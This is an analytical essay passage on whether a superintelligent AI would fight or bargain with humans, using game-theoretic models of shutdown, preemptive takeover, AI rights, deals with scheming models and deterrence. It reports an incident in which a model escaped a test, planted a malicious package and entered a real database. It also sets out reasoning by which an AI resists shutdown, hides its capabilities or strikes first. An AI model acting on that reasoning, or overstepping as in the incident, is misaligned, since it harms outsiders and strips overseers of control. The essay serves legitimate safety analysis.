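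If a small motive has a 20% chance of failing, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance that one exists and works is 68% using his own figure for its existence, 40% using Christiano's lower limit and about 10% using the reader's figure. These are guesses about the motives of a kind of mind that nobody has built, and no experiment can yet show which is right. The reader's objection is also less decisive than it looks, because an AI could acquire a weak concern for people along with much stronger goals that conflict with theirs, just as many humans who are fond of animals have cleared forests.

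### Recklessness without malice

AI systems have already harmed outsiders without any sign of wanting to. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open.

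The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. Getting money became an instrumental goal, and the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

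Anthropic's investigators replayed the episode from a point just before the model committed to the plan, and changed the evidence it saw. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

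Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide what the model had done. The behavior is closer to Greenblatt's worry about preferences that an AI has but never acts on than to the indifference that Soares describes. An agent that did not care about outsiders at all would have carried on after learning for certain that they were real. Mythos 5 behaved more like an agent with a weak preference against harming them, which it set aside for its task whenever the facts left any room for doubt.

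The episode is very weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Mythos 5 needed only enough money to buy a phone number, so its behaviour is no evidence that an AI would try to take the Sun's entire energy output. The harm was small, the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public models were off, and the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, partly with other AI models as judges, though it has given the research group METR access for an independent investigation.

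The recklessness also varies between models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies about their real-world behaviour.

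## Hostility and striking first

A superintelligence that was willing to leave people their sunlight could still attack them because they might harm it. The term H in the first section's inequality is the value of removing this threat.

Hatred and strategic hostility would give a superintelligence different reasons to attack. An agent that hates the other side wants it to suffer or die, while a strategically hostile agent wants to remove the other side's power to do harm and has no reason to keep fighting once it has done so. The United States, for example, occupied Japan in 1945, dissolved its armed forces and then helped rebuild its economy. Disarmament would not have satisfied an occupier that wanted the Japanese dead.

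The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that hates humans, and somebody could build one on purpose, but developers have no commercial reason to. An AI with almost any other goal could still be hostile for strategic reasons, because it would have a reason to stay switched on and humans may be able to switch it off.

### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think he is about to.

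In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) turns this into a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some chance P of attacking for no good reason. A side that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Attacking is better when

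P > 1 − h

If winning is worth half as much as peace, a side should strike first only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack anyway. That threshold falls to 5% if winning is worth 95% as much as peace.

If both sides know that P is below the limit, neither has a reason to shoot in self-defence, so neither has to worry that the other will. If P is even slightly above the limit for one side, that side attacks, and the other foresees this and attacks too. The fears therefore do not build on one another as the burglar story suggests. When the sides take turns, small chances add up, so a 1% chance of an irrational attack at each turn comes to just over 50% after 69 turns. If the total is over the limit, whoever moves first attacks at once.

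According to Schelling, nervousness can cause a gradual spiral of fear that calculation alone would not, because each side's signs of nerves frighten the other. An imperfect warning system can also cause one. A country that fears a surprise attack will set its radar to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch by accident. Its enemy then has more to fear and makes its own radar more sensitive.

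An AI company could face a similar problem. If it sets its monitoring to catch every sign of revolt, it will sometimes shut down an AI that was cooperating, and an AI that knows this has more reason to revolt.

Schelling also shows that a side can gain by giving up some of its ability to surprise the other. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. A powerful AI that wanted peace might have a similar reason to let humans watch what it was doing.

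### When an AI would gain by fighting

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when an AI that humans might shut down would do better to take over. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it is running, and at each step humans permanently shut it down with probability p. Its discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next step's reward compared with the same reward now.

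If the AI never fights, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over at once, it loses the reward for that step and pays a cost C, but it is safe from then on:

γ / (1 − γ) − C

For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 minus C, where C is what the AI loses by fighting. The AI gains by fighting if C is below about 48.7, which is nearly half the value of victory. Impatient AIs fight less, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 would not fight even if C were zero and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step.

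"Fighting" here covers anything that permanently ends human control, including disabling an off switch. The 48.7 is therefore what the AI would give up to disempower people. In this model, it would gain nothing more by killing them afterwards.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s and that humans shut the AI down if it fails. Fighting is then worth 99s − C, where C is what the AI loses by fighting, whether or not it succeeds. If C is 0, the AI needs a success chance above 50.25 / 99, or about 51%, for fighting to be the better choice. If C is 10, it needs about 61%. Whether fighting is the better choice also depends heavily on p, the probability that humans shut down an AI that behaves well.

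| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Most the AI would pay for a certain win | Success chance it needs if fighting costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0 | 100 | Nothing | It would not fight |

An AI that expects humans to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it would strike first even with a one in ten chance of success. If it expected humans to leave it running, it would strike only when success was very likely.

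An AI that is growing stronger also has a reason to wait. The model leaves this out because it keeps the losses from conflict and the odds of success fixed. Suppose the AI has a 51% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in ten steps. Attacking now is worth about 50, while waiting is worth about 82, even with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. Humans who expected this would have a reason to act while they could still win.

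### Whether peace can hold

Saklakov then claims that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace with humans is possible. In his game, humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. A stable peace would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If humans trust an AI that gains by fighting, it fights. Humans foresee this and shut it down first, which the AI also foresees.

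The weak step in Saklakov's argument is its treatment of trust. He calculates the value of cooperating with a fixed chance of shutdown, even when humans have decided to trust the AI. If trust means that they leave it running, the chance is zero. Cooperation is then worth 100 to the AI, more than the 99 it could get from a takeover that was certain to succeed without losses, so peace is an equilibrium after all. He notes that an AI that expected an attack would have more reason to fight, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to an AI that expects to be safe.

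This keeps the peace only if the AI's trust is nearly complete. When a takeover is certain to succeed but reduces the AI's payoff by 10, the AI prefers peace if the chance of shutdown stays below about one in 800 per step. When the takeover carries no such penalty, the limit is about one in 10,000. Few human institutions could make a promise that reliable, and the AI would also have to believe it.

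The claim also fails, though less importantly, when the AI would do exactly as well by fighting as by cooperating. Peace is still an equilibrium in that case, because the AI can't do better by fighting, but the slightest change in the AI's prospects could end it.

### Humans and AI under present law

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law now makes such trust impossible. According to the paper, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. The developer also has good reason to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. If the AI resisted, courts, police and perhaps the army would take the developer's side, so the AI would have a reason to disable all of them.

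AI companies routinely retire their models. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, less than two years after releasing it. Today's models can't do much about this, but a more capable one with its own goals would know roughly how long it had before its developer retired it.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a simple game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans "attack" by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

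| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that they chose the figures for illustration.

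Salib and Goldstein's game is harsher than Schelling's. Schelling's burglar and householder both prefer peace to a successful ambush, so only fear can make them shoot. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side would attack even an opponent it knew to be harmless, to gain the resources that opponent was using. The extra 2,000 for attacking a peaceful opponent therefore includes R as well as H.

Salib and Goldstein assume the order of the payoffs and concede that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If an AI still needed people to run its power stations, a successful attack might be worth less to it than peace. In that case, it would attack only if it expected humans to attack.

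### Giving AI something to lose

Threatening a rebellious AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. In their example, humans make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that its payoff from obeying is 1,500, compared with 1,000 from rebelling. Humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave it alone.

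This solution is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep 3,000 for themselves. Humans could also take the right away later, and the AI would know this.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to fight would spare both sides a war, but neither could rely on it, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own projects. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue because people who could freely destroy it would have no reason to offer a fair price.

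In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack permanently ends trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

That sum leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein set discounting aside, saying that it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But for an agent with Saklakov's discount factor of 0.99 per round, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 today, so the agent would prefer to attack for 5,000. It would prefer trade only if its discount factor were above 0.9994 per round. How patient that requires an AI to be depends on how long a round lasts. An AI that trades every day can discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, while one that trades once a year must discount it by less than 0.06% a year.

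The new rights would not remove the danger, even with a patient AI. An AI that expected humans to attack would still do better to attack too, so peace and war would both be equilibria. The rights would turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like Schelling's game, in which each side needs to be confident that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein think humans could build that confidence by granting the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to demand them. Humans would be giving something up, so an AI would have more reason to believe they were sincere.

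They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about humans, but none of these groups could copy itself or outgrow its trading partners within a few years.

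### How far the rights would protect people

An AI with money could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could remove whatever chance humans had of defeating it. They reply that, without rights, such an AI would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the war. They would also forbid AI systems from buying weapons, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Fines could deter an AI once it had property to lose.

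The defence depends on the claim that war is otherwise almost certain, which follows from the assumed payoffs. If humans and a moderately powerful AI could have lived together without the rights, then granting the rights might create a danger that wasn't there. The delay itself could also harm humans, since they might have won the earlier war.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. A court can fine an AI only while humans can seize its property, and a ban on self-improvement works only while humans can detect a breach. Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving an AI rights makes no difference if it could overpower humanity with little loss to itself and would gain nothing from trade: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is meant for the period before such an AI exists. It could protect people from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence still gained by trading with them, or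 if peace during that period had given humans time to make the superintelligence safe.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) suggest that developers should gradually give a maturing AI more freedom, as parents do with a child. They draw on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argues that trying to control an AI could cause the catastrophe that control was meant to prevent. He thinks humans and an AI that could destroy each other might go to war even if the danger were brief.

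Saklakov's formulas show both the appeal and the risk of loosening control over an AI. Suppose an AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step and has a 30% chance of taking over if it tries. Attacking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 51%, so it cooperates. If humans relax their control, the chance of shutdown might fall to 0.1%, which raises the threshold to 92%. But if the extra freedom also raised the AI's chance of winning to 95%, it would now attack. Loosening control therefore makes peace safer only if it raises the threshold by more than it raises the AI's chance of winning.

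### What a very strong AI would have to fear

An AI that humans could no longer shut down would be in the bottom row of the table, where cooperation is worth more than a takeover. Its strength would make victory certain but also remove its reason to fight. Strategic hostility should therefore be greatest in an AI that has a good chance of winning but that humans could still stop. A superintelligence might pass through this stage before it was safe from shutdown, and it could do so without killing anyone if it disabled every means of shutting it down.

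Humans would still have one way to threaten a superintelligence. Having built one, they might be able to build another with comparable abilities but different goals. Salib and Goldstein describe a milder version of this threat when they point out that owners will want to replace a misaligned AI with a better one. Owners could no longer retire an AI that had escaped them, but it might later have to fight the AI they built to replace it.

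An established AI would have a strong reason to act before humans finished building a more capable rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race between developers to build a human-level AI. A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait safely, because its enemy knows it could hit back. The paper assumes that the winner of the AI race becomes so dominant that the loser can't retaliate. If that is right, an established AI that waited until the rival was finished might be unable to stop it.

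This threat should be greatest in the first months or years, then fade. If the established AI's industry doubled every year, a rival that appeared ten years later would start about a thousand times smaller. It would be less of a threat unless it could take over existing machines or was much better at planning.

Even a small remaining danger from humans could matter more to the AI than Earth's resources. Suppose humans left to themselves had a one in a million chance of ever building a rival, and the rival would take half of everything the AI could eventually use. The expected loss would be one part in two million of those resources, more than 500 times what Greenblatt thinks the AI would give up by keeping people alive. An AI willing to give up Earth's resources to keep people alive might therefore still be unwilling to accept this risk.

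But the AI could reduce the risk of a rival without killing people. Training a powerful AI takes advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, which are much easier to find and seize than eight billion people. If controlling these resources cut the chance of a rival to one in a billion, the expected loss would fall to one part in two billion, and a weak preference for human survival might again be enough for the AI to spare people. Better training methods could allow people to build a rival with fewer chips, so the AI might have to keep watching them for as long as they existed.

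The calculation is less favourable to humans if a rival AI already exists. Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI might attack humans first to gain an advantage over another, for instance by seizing their data centres before its rival could. Humans might also try to play the two AIs against each other, which would give each a reason to see humans as a weapon the other could use. Either AI could then want to disarm people quickly, even if they posed no threat on their own, and it might not have time to do so carefully.

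## Why rivals fight when a bargain would cost less

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could foresee the likely result, they could agree on something close to it and share what the war would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon therefore argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that explaining a war takes more than showing that a country could expect to gain from it. The explanation must also show why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred. A superintelligence with reasons to attack humans or another AI would face the same choice between fighting and bargaining.

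### The range of possible deals

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth $100. The stronger side would win a war 70% of the time and the winner would take everything, but the war would cost each side $10. Fighting is worth $60 to the stronger side ($70 minus $10) and $20 to the weaker side ($30 minus $10). Any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $80 is better for both. If they split the prize 70:30, each saves the $10 it would have spent on the war.

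More generally, let p be the stronger side's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to the stronger and weaker sides, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if the stronger side's share, x, satisfies

p − a < x < p + b

Such a deal always exists if war costs something, the sides agree on the odds of winning, neither enjoys gambling for such high stakes, and they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks dividing the prize is rarely a real obstacle, because rivals can pay each other or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

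A deal within this range can still be bad for the weaker side, which may have owned the whole prize before the stronger side arrived. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. In the example, humans who used to have $100 would do better to accept $21 than to fight.

### When victory is almost certain

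Now suppose a superintelligence has a 99.9% chance of winning, and war would cost each side a thousandth of the prize. The superintelligence would rather fight than accept less than 0.998 of the prize, so humans could keep at most 0.002. The most the weaker side can ever keep is

(1 − p) + a

which is the stronger side's chance of losing plus its cost of fighting. Whether people could live on this depends on what the two sides are dividing.

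| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of war | Most the weaker side can keep | If the prize is Earth's land | If the prize is the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60 million km² | 900 million times the sunlight Earth gets |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 300,000 km² | 4.4 million times |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 300 km² | 4,400 times |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

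In the second row, humans would keep an area about the size of Italy. Eight billion people would live there as densely as people do in Manhattan, and would struggle to feed themselves. But the same fraction of the Sun's output would be far more than they could use.

The last column is too generous because it sets the cost of war at a fixed share of the prize. In a war on Earth, the AI would lose the same machines and months however much it hoped to own later, so the cost is a smaller share of a larger prize. Mohseni similarly argues that the harm humans can do will shrink relative to what AI can produce.

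Even so, the losses from war might not shrink enough to make it worthwhile. An AI certain to win would still be worse off fighting if the war delayed it longer than sparing people would, which Christiano thinks is about a month. If humans had even a one in a million chance of winning, a patient AI should be willing to give up a millionth of everything to avoid the war, far more than Greenblatt thinks it would have to give up to keep people alive.

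These figures are the most humans could keep. The least is close to nothing, since in the second row fighting is worth nothing to them (a 0.001 chance of winning minus a cost of 0.001). An AI that could make one final offer would have no reason to offer more than it takes to prevent a war. People who could not survive on its offer would have nothing to lose by fighting, and even a hopeless war would cause the AI some loss. It should therefore offer them enough to live on if that share is less than (1 − p) + a.

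In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, Salib's co-author on the proposal for AI rights, applies Fearon's model only to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He writes that models of this kind have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

Under the formula, he is right at the extreme, where the weaker side's largest possible share falls to zero. Before that point, the comparison with ants is misleading because humans, unlike ants, could understand a superintelligence's terms and keep to them. A bargain would therefore remain possible for as long as the superintelligence could lose something by fighting.

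### Misjudged strength

Goldstein thinks humans and AI could easily fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. They might disagree about who would win, the AI's power might be growing, or they might have no shared limits on how to fight.

If rivals disagree about their odds of winning a war, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose an AI and humans are competing for $100, and war would cost each side $10. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it won't accept less than $60. If humans think they have a 60% chance, they won't accept less than $50, and $100 can't cover both demands. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 100% plus both sides' costs as a share of the prize, which comes to 120% here. If war costs each side only 0.1% of the prize, the limit falls to 100.2%, so smaller errors in the estimates can lead to war. However,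 humans who expected to die if they lost would count their losses from war as much higher.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. The odds of winning a war can't be read from an AI's test scores, and nobody has fought a war of this kind. Weapons that kill people may have no effect on software. People who think of AI as a tool may not believe it could fight at all, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

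Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, but Fearon argues that rivals can't simply compare what they know. Each side gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can take the other at its word. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If an AI showed engineers how it could shut down the power grid, they would believe it and then fix the weakness.

A highly capable AI could also have the opposite incentive, to look weak, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be that capable. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its abilities if it would lose little enough by hiding them, tests are unlikely to expose it and highly capable AIs are not too common. This includes AIs whose goals match those of humans, so hiding them is not evidence of bad intentions.

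That weakens Goldstein's remedies for misjudged strength, which include better tests, war games and research into how AI systems work internally. Tests may fail when humans most need an accurate result. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability.

### Growing power

Humans and an AI could also go to war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one side is growing stronger and can't commit to keeping today's terms.

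Suppose the prize yields 1 every year and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so owning it forever is worth 10. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on. War reduces each side's payoff by 1.

- If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.
- If the AI gave humans 65% of the yield every year, humans would get 6.5 and the AI 3.5. Both would be better off than after a war.
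- Next year, however, war would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the AI and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to humans. The AI could then demand everything, and humans would do no better by fighting.

Humans can foresee this. The AI can give them at most all of this year's yield in a form it couldn't take back, so peace is worth 1 to them and war 6. So they attack, although both sides would have preferred the 65% deal.

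The general condition for an early attack by the declining side is

γp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − γ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, γ is the discount factor, and b is the declining side's cost of war, measured in years of yield. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.51 and the right-hand side is 0.01.

This can happen even if the AI isn't planning an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later. Goldstein points out that the AI can follow the same reasoning and may strike first to avoid being caught. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

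Humans could also act early without a war, by halting the AI's development. In Mohseni's model, this can leave both sides worse off than a deal the AI could have bound itself to keep.

Under the formula, the danger is greatest when an AI is weak but people expect it to become strong soon. If the AI already had a 90% chance of winning and would be certain to win next year, humans would do better to accept whatever it offered. But humans might not act early even when the formula implies they should, because they don't make decisions as a single side and the companies that own the AI profit from its growth.

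Slower growth in the AI's power would help both sides. If its chance of winning rose only once, from 30% to 34%, the AI could give humans all of the first year's yield and then take 44% a year. Humans would get 6.04, slightly more than the 6 they could expect from war. The AI would get 3.96, nearly twice what it could expect from war. The AI would therefore have a reason to stop at 34% if it could prove that it would. Fearon notes that rising states can have the same reason to limit their strength.

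This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict AI systems from improving AI systems. These limits, like Salib and Goldstein's ban on self-improvement, work only while humans can detect violations.

Some bargains also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, so humans can demand more from it afterwards, while an AI that is allowed to improve itself becomes stronger and can demand more from humans. Goldstein compares this to the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. A compromise doesn't solve the problem, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

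### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause explains how a war over something limited could turn into a fight to the death. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

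Human enemies have often managed this with what Schelling called focal points, limits that both sides recognise without negotiating them. Examples include a river, a coastline and the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs. Such limits work best when each side can retaliate in kind if the other breaks them. An army may spare enemy civilians partly because it wants the enemy to spare its own.

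An AI may have no civilians to protect and no reason to fear a plague. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry deliberately. Humans could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each city with a group of computers they would destroy in retaliation. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed similar "price lists" in 1955.

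This is the weakest of Fearon's three causes. He doubts that two countries that both wanted restraint would fail to coordinate, since they could talk to each other. Humans and AI systems also share languages, though talking would help much less if neither side believed the other. AI also has plenty of physical things to lose, including power stations and chip factories.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

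Recent work on deals with misaligned AI focuses on systems too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI expects its developer to replace it soon with a stronger model that may not share its goals, so its best option could be to help humans control that model.

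The AI might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until researchers had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

A more capable AI could ask for far more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values every additional unit of resources equally. Such an AI would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, and it might not believe an offer that large. Forethought therefore suggests training AI systems so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last, which makes a small, safe payment more attractive than a large gamble.

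In its main example, the AI's satisfaction from owning w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value the AI places on what it owns can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.5 to it. An offer of about $394 is worth slightly more, even if the AI thinks humans are only 51% likely to pay. At a 10% annual return, $394 would earn about 10 cents a day.

The payment needed depends more on how much the AI trusts humans to pay than on how ambitious it is. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. If it were less than 50% sure, no amount would be enough. Forethought accepts that the method fails for an AI that is almost certain it could take over, because the AI would have to be even more certain that humans would pay.

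Developers would also have to get the degree of risk aversion roughly right. An AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 it was almost sure to get away with, instead of earning a larger but less certain wage.

### What would make a promise believable

An AI has good reasons to doubt any offer from humans. Developers choose what it learns and sees, and they routinely test it with invented situations, so the offer might be another test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that AI systems lack the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, so humans could pay an AI and then take the money back. An AI that confesses to being misaligned could also lose out, since its developer might retrain it.

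Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposed that companies adopt a policy on when they will tell AI systems the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out what such a policy might contain. The company would reserve a pair of written markers for statements it guarantees are true. It would stop outsiders from using the markers, log every authorised use and publish quarterly compliance reports. It would also aim to compensate AI systems harmed by accepting fake offers.

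An AI might learn about the policy from public discussion in its training data. But the company selects that data, so it could fake the discussion as well. Forethought hopes that advanced models could tell the difference, or would doubt that a company would go to that trouble. The policy would also restrict some useful safety tests, since researchers could no longer make false offers freely.

A record of kept promises would be better evidence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. They also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. However, offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than letting it raise its objection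 with Fish did. The experiment is a small start on a record of honest dealing, but it gives little reason to think that payment works.

Humans have just as much reason to doubt an AI's promises. If an AI promises never to seize power, they can't check that promise until it is too late, whereas they can check a security hole in an afternoon. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly. The AI would hand over something humans could verify at once, and humans would pay in a form they couldn't easily take back. But Transformer points out that an AI that knew humans would pay $5,000 for evidence of past scheming might scheme in order to sell the evidence.

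Solving the problem of growing power requires a lasting promise, which a quick exchange doesn't provide. Mohseni argues that humans should build ways to bind an AI while they can still halt its development, because the AI would have more influence over the terms of any later arrangement. He also asks who would enforce the promise once humans had lost their power. Enforcement would have to come from another AI that cared about humans or from a constraint inside the first AI. Mohseni counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, so a deal meant to replace alignment would still depend on it.

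AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, according to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI that binds itself to erase any private information it receives. Such an AI could inspect both sides' weapons, report the odds of victory and forget the rest, which would remove one of Fearon's causes of war. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the same ability makes extortion easier, because an AI could also commit itself to carrying out a threat.

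## Deterrence by humans and by rival AI systems

A weaker side that can't trust a stronger one to keep a bargain may still be able to deter an attack by making it look like a bad choice. One way is denial, which means making an attack look likely to fail, as a country does when it builds a missile shield. Another is punishment, such as aiming missiles at an enemy's cities so that an attack would likely bring retaliation even if it succeeded.

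Suppose victory over humans would bring a superintelligence 100 and the attack would cost it 10. Denial works if defences push its chance of success below 10%, because the attack then costs more than it can expect to gain. Punishment works through qL in the first section's inequality, the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss it would bring. It deters an attack when

qL > R + H − K − V

The right-hand side is the attacker's gain before subtracting the expected loss from retaliation. In the example, this gain is 90 if victory is certain and living humans are worth nothing to the AI. If humans have a 10% chance of retaliating, they must be able to cause a loss of more than 900 to deter an attack.

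### What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible if the side making it could carry it out and would have reason to. A weaker side may struggle to meet either condition.

Weapons can deter a superintelligence only if they would survive its attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy in a first strike, as Katzke and Futerman recall in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A superintelligence that feared retaliation would have to disable nearly all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each one, about 120 would remain. Even at 99.99%, there would be a 70% chance that at least one remained. This assumes that the warheads fail independently, but one flaw in a command system could disable hundreds at once.

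Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that states can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and that a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam the launchers would probably miss dozens of warheads. Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear arsenals, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

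Surviving warheads would deter a superintelligence only if they could destroy something it needed. A few nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere could wreck power grids and electronics across a continent, which Delaney thinks would set AI development back by years. They would also cut off the electricity that people rely on for water, food and hospitals.

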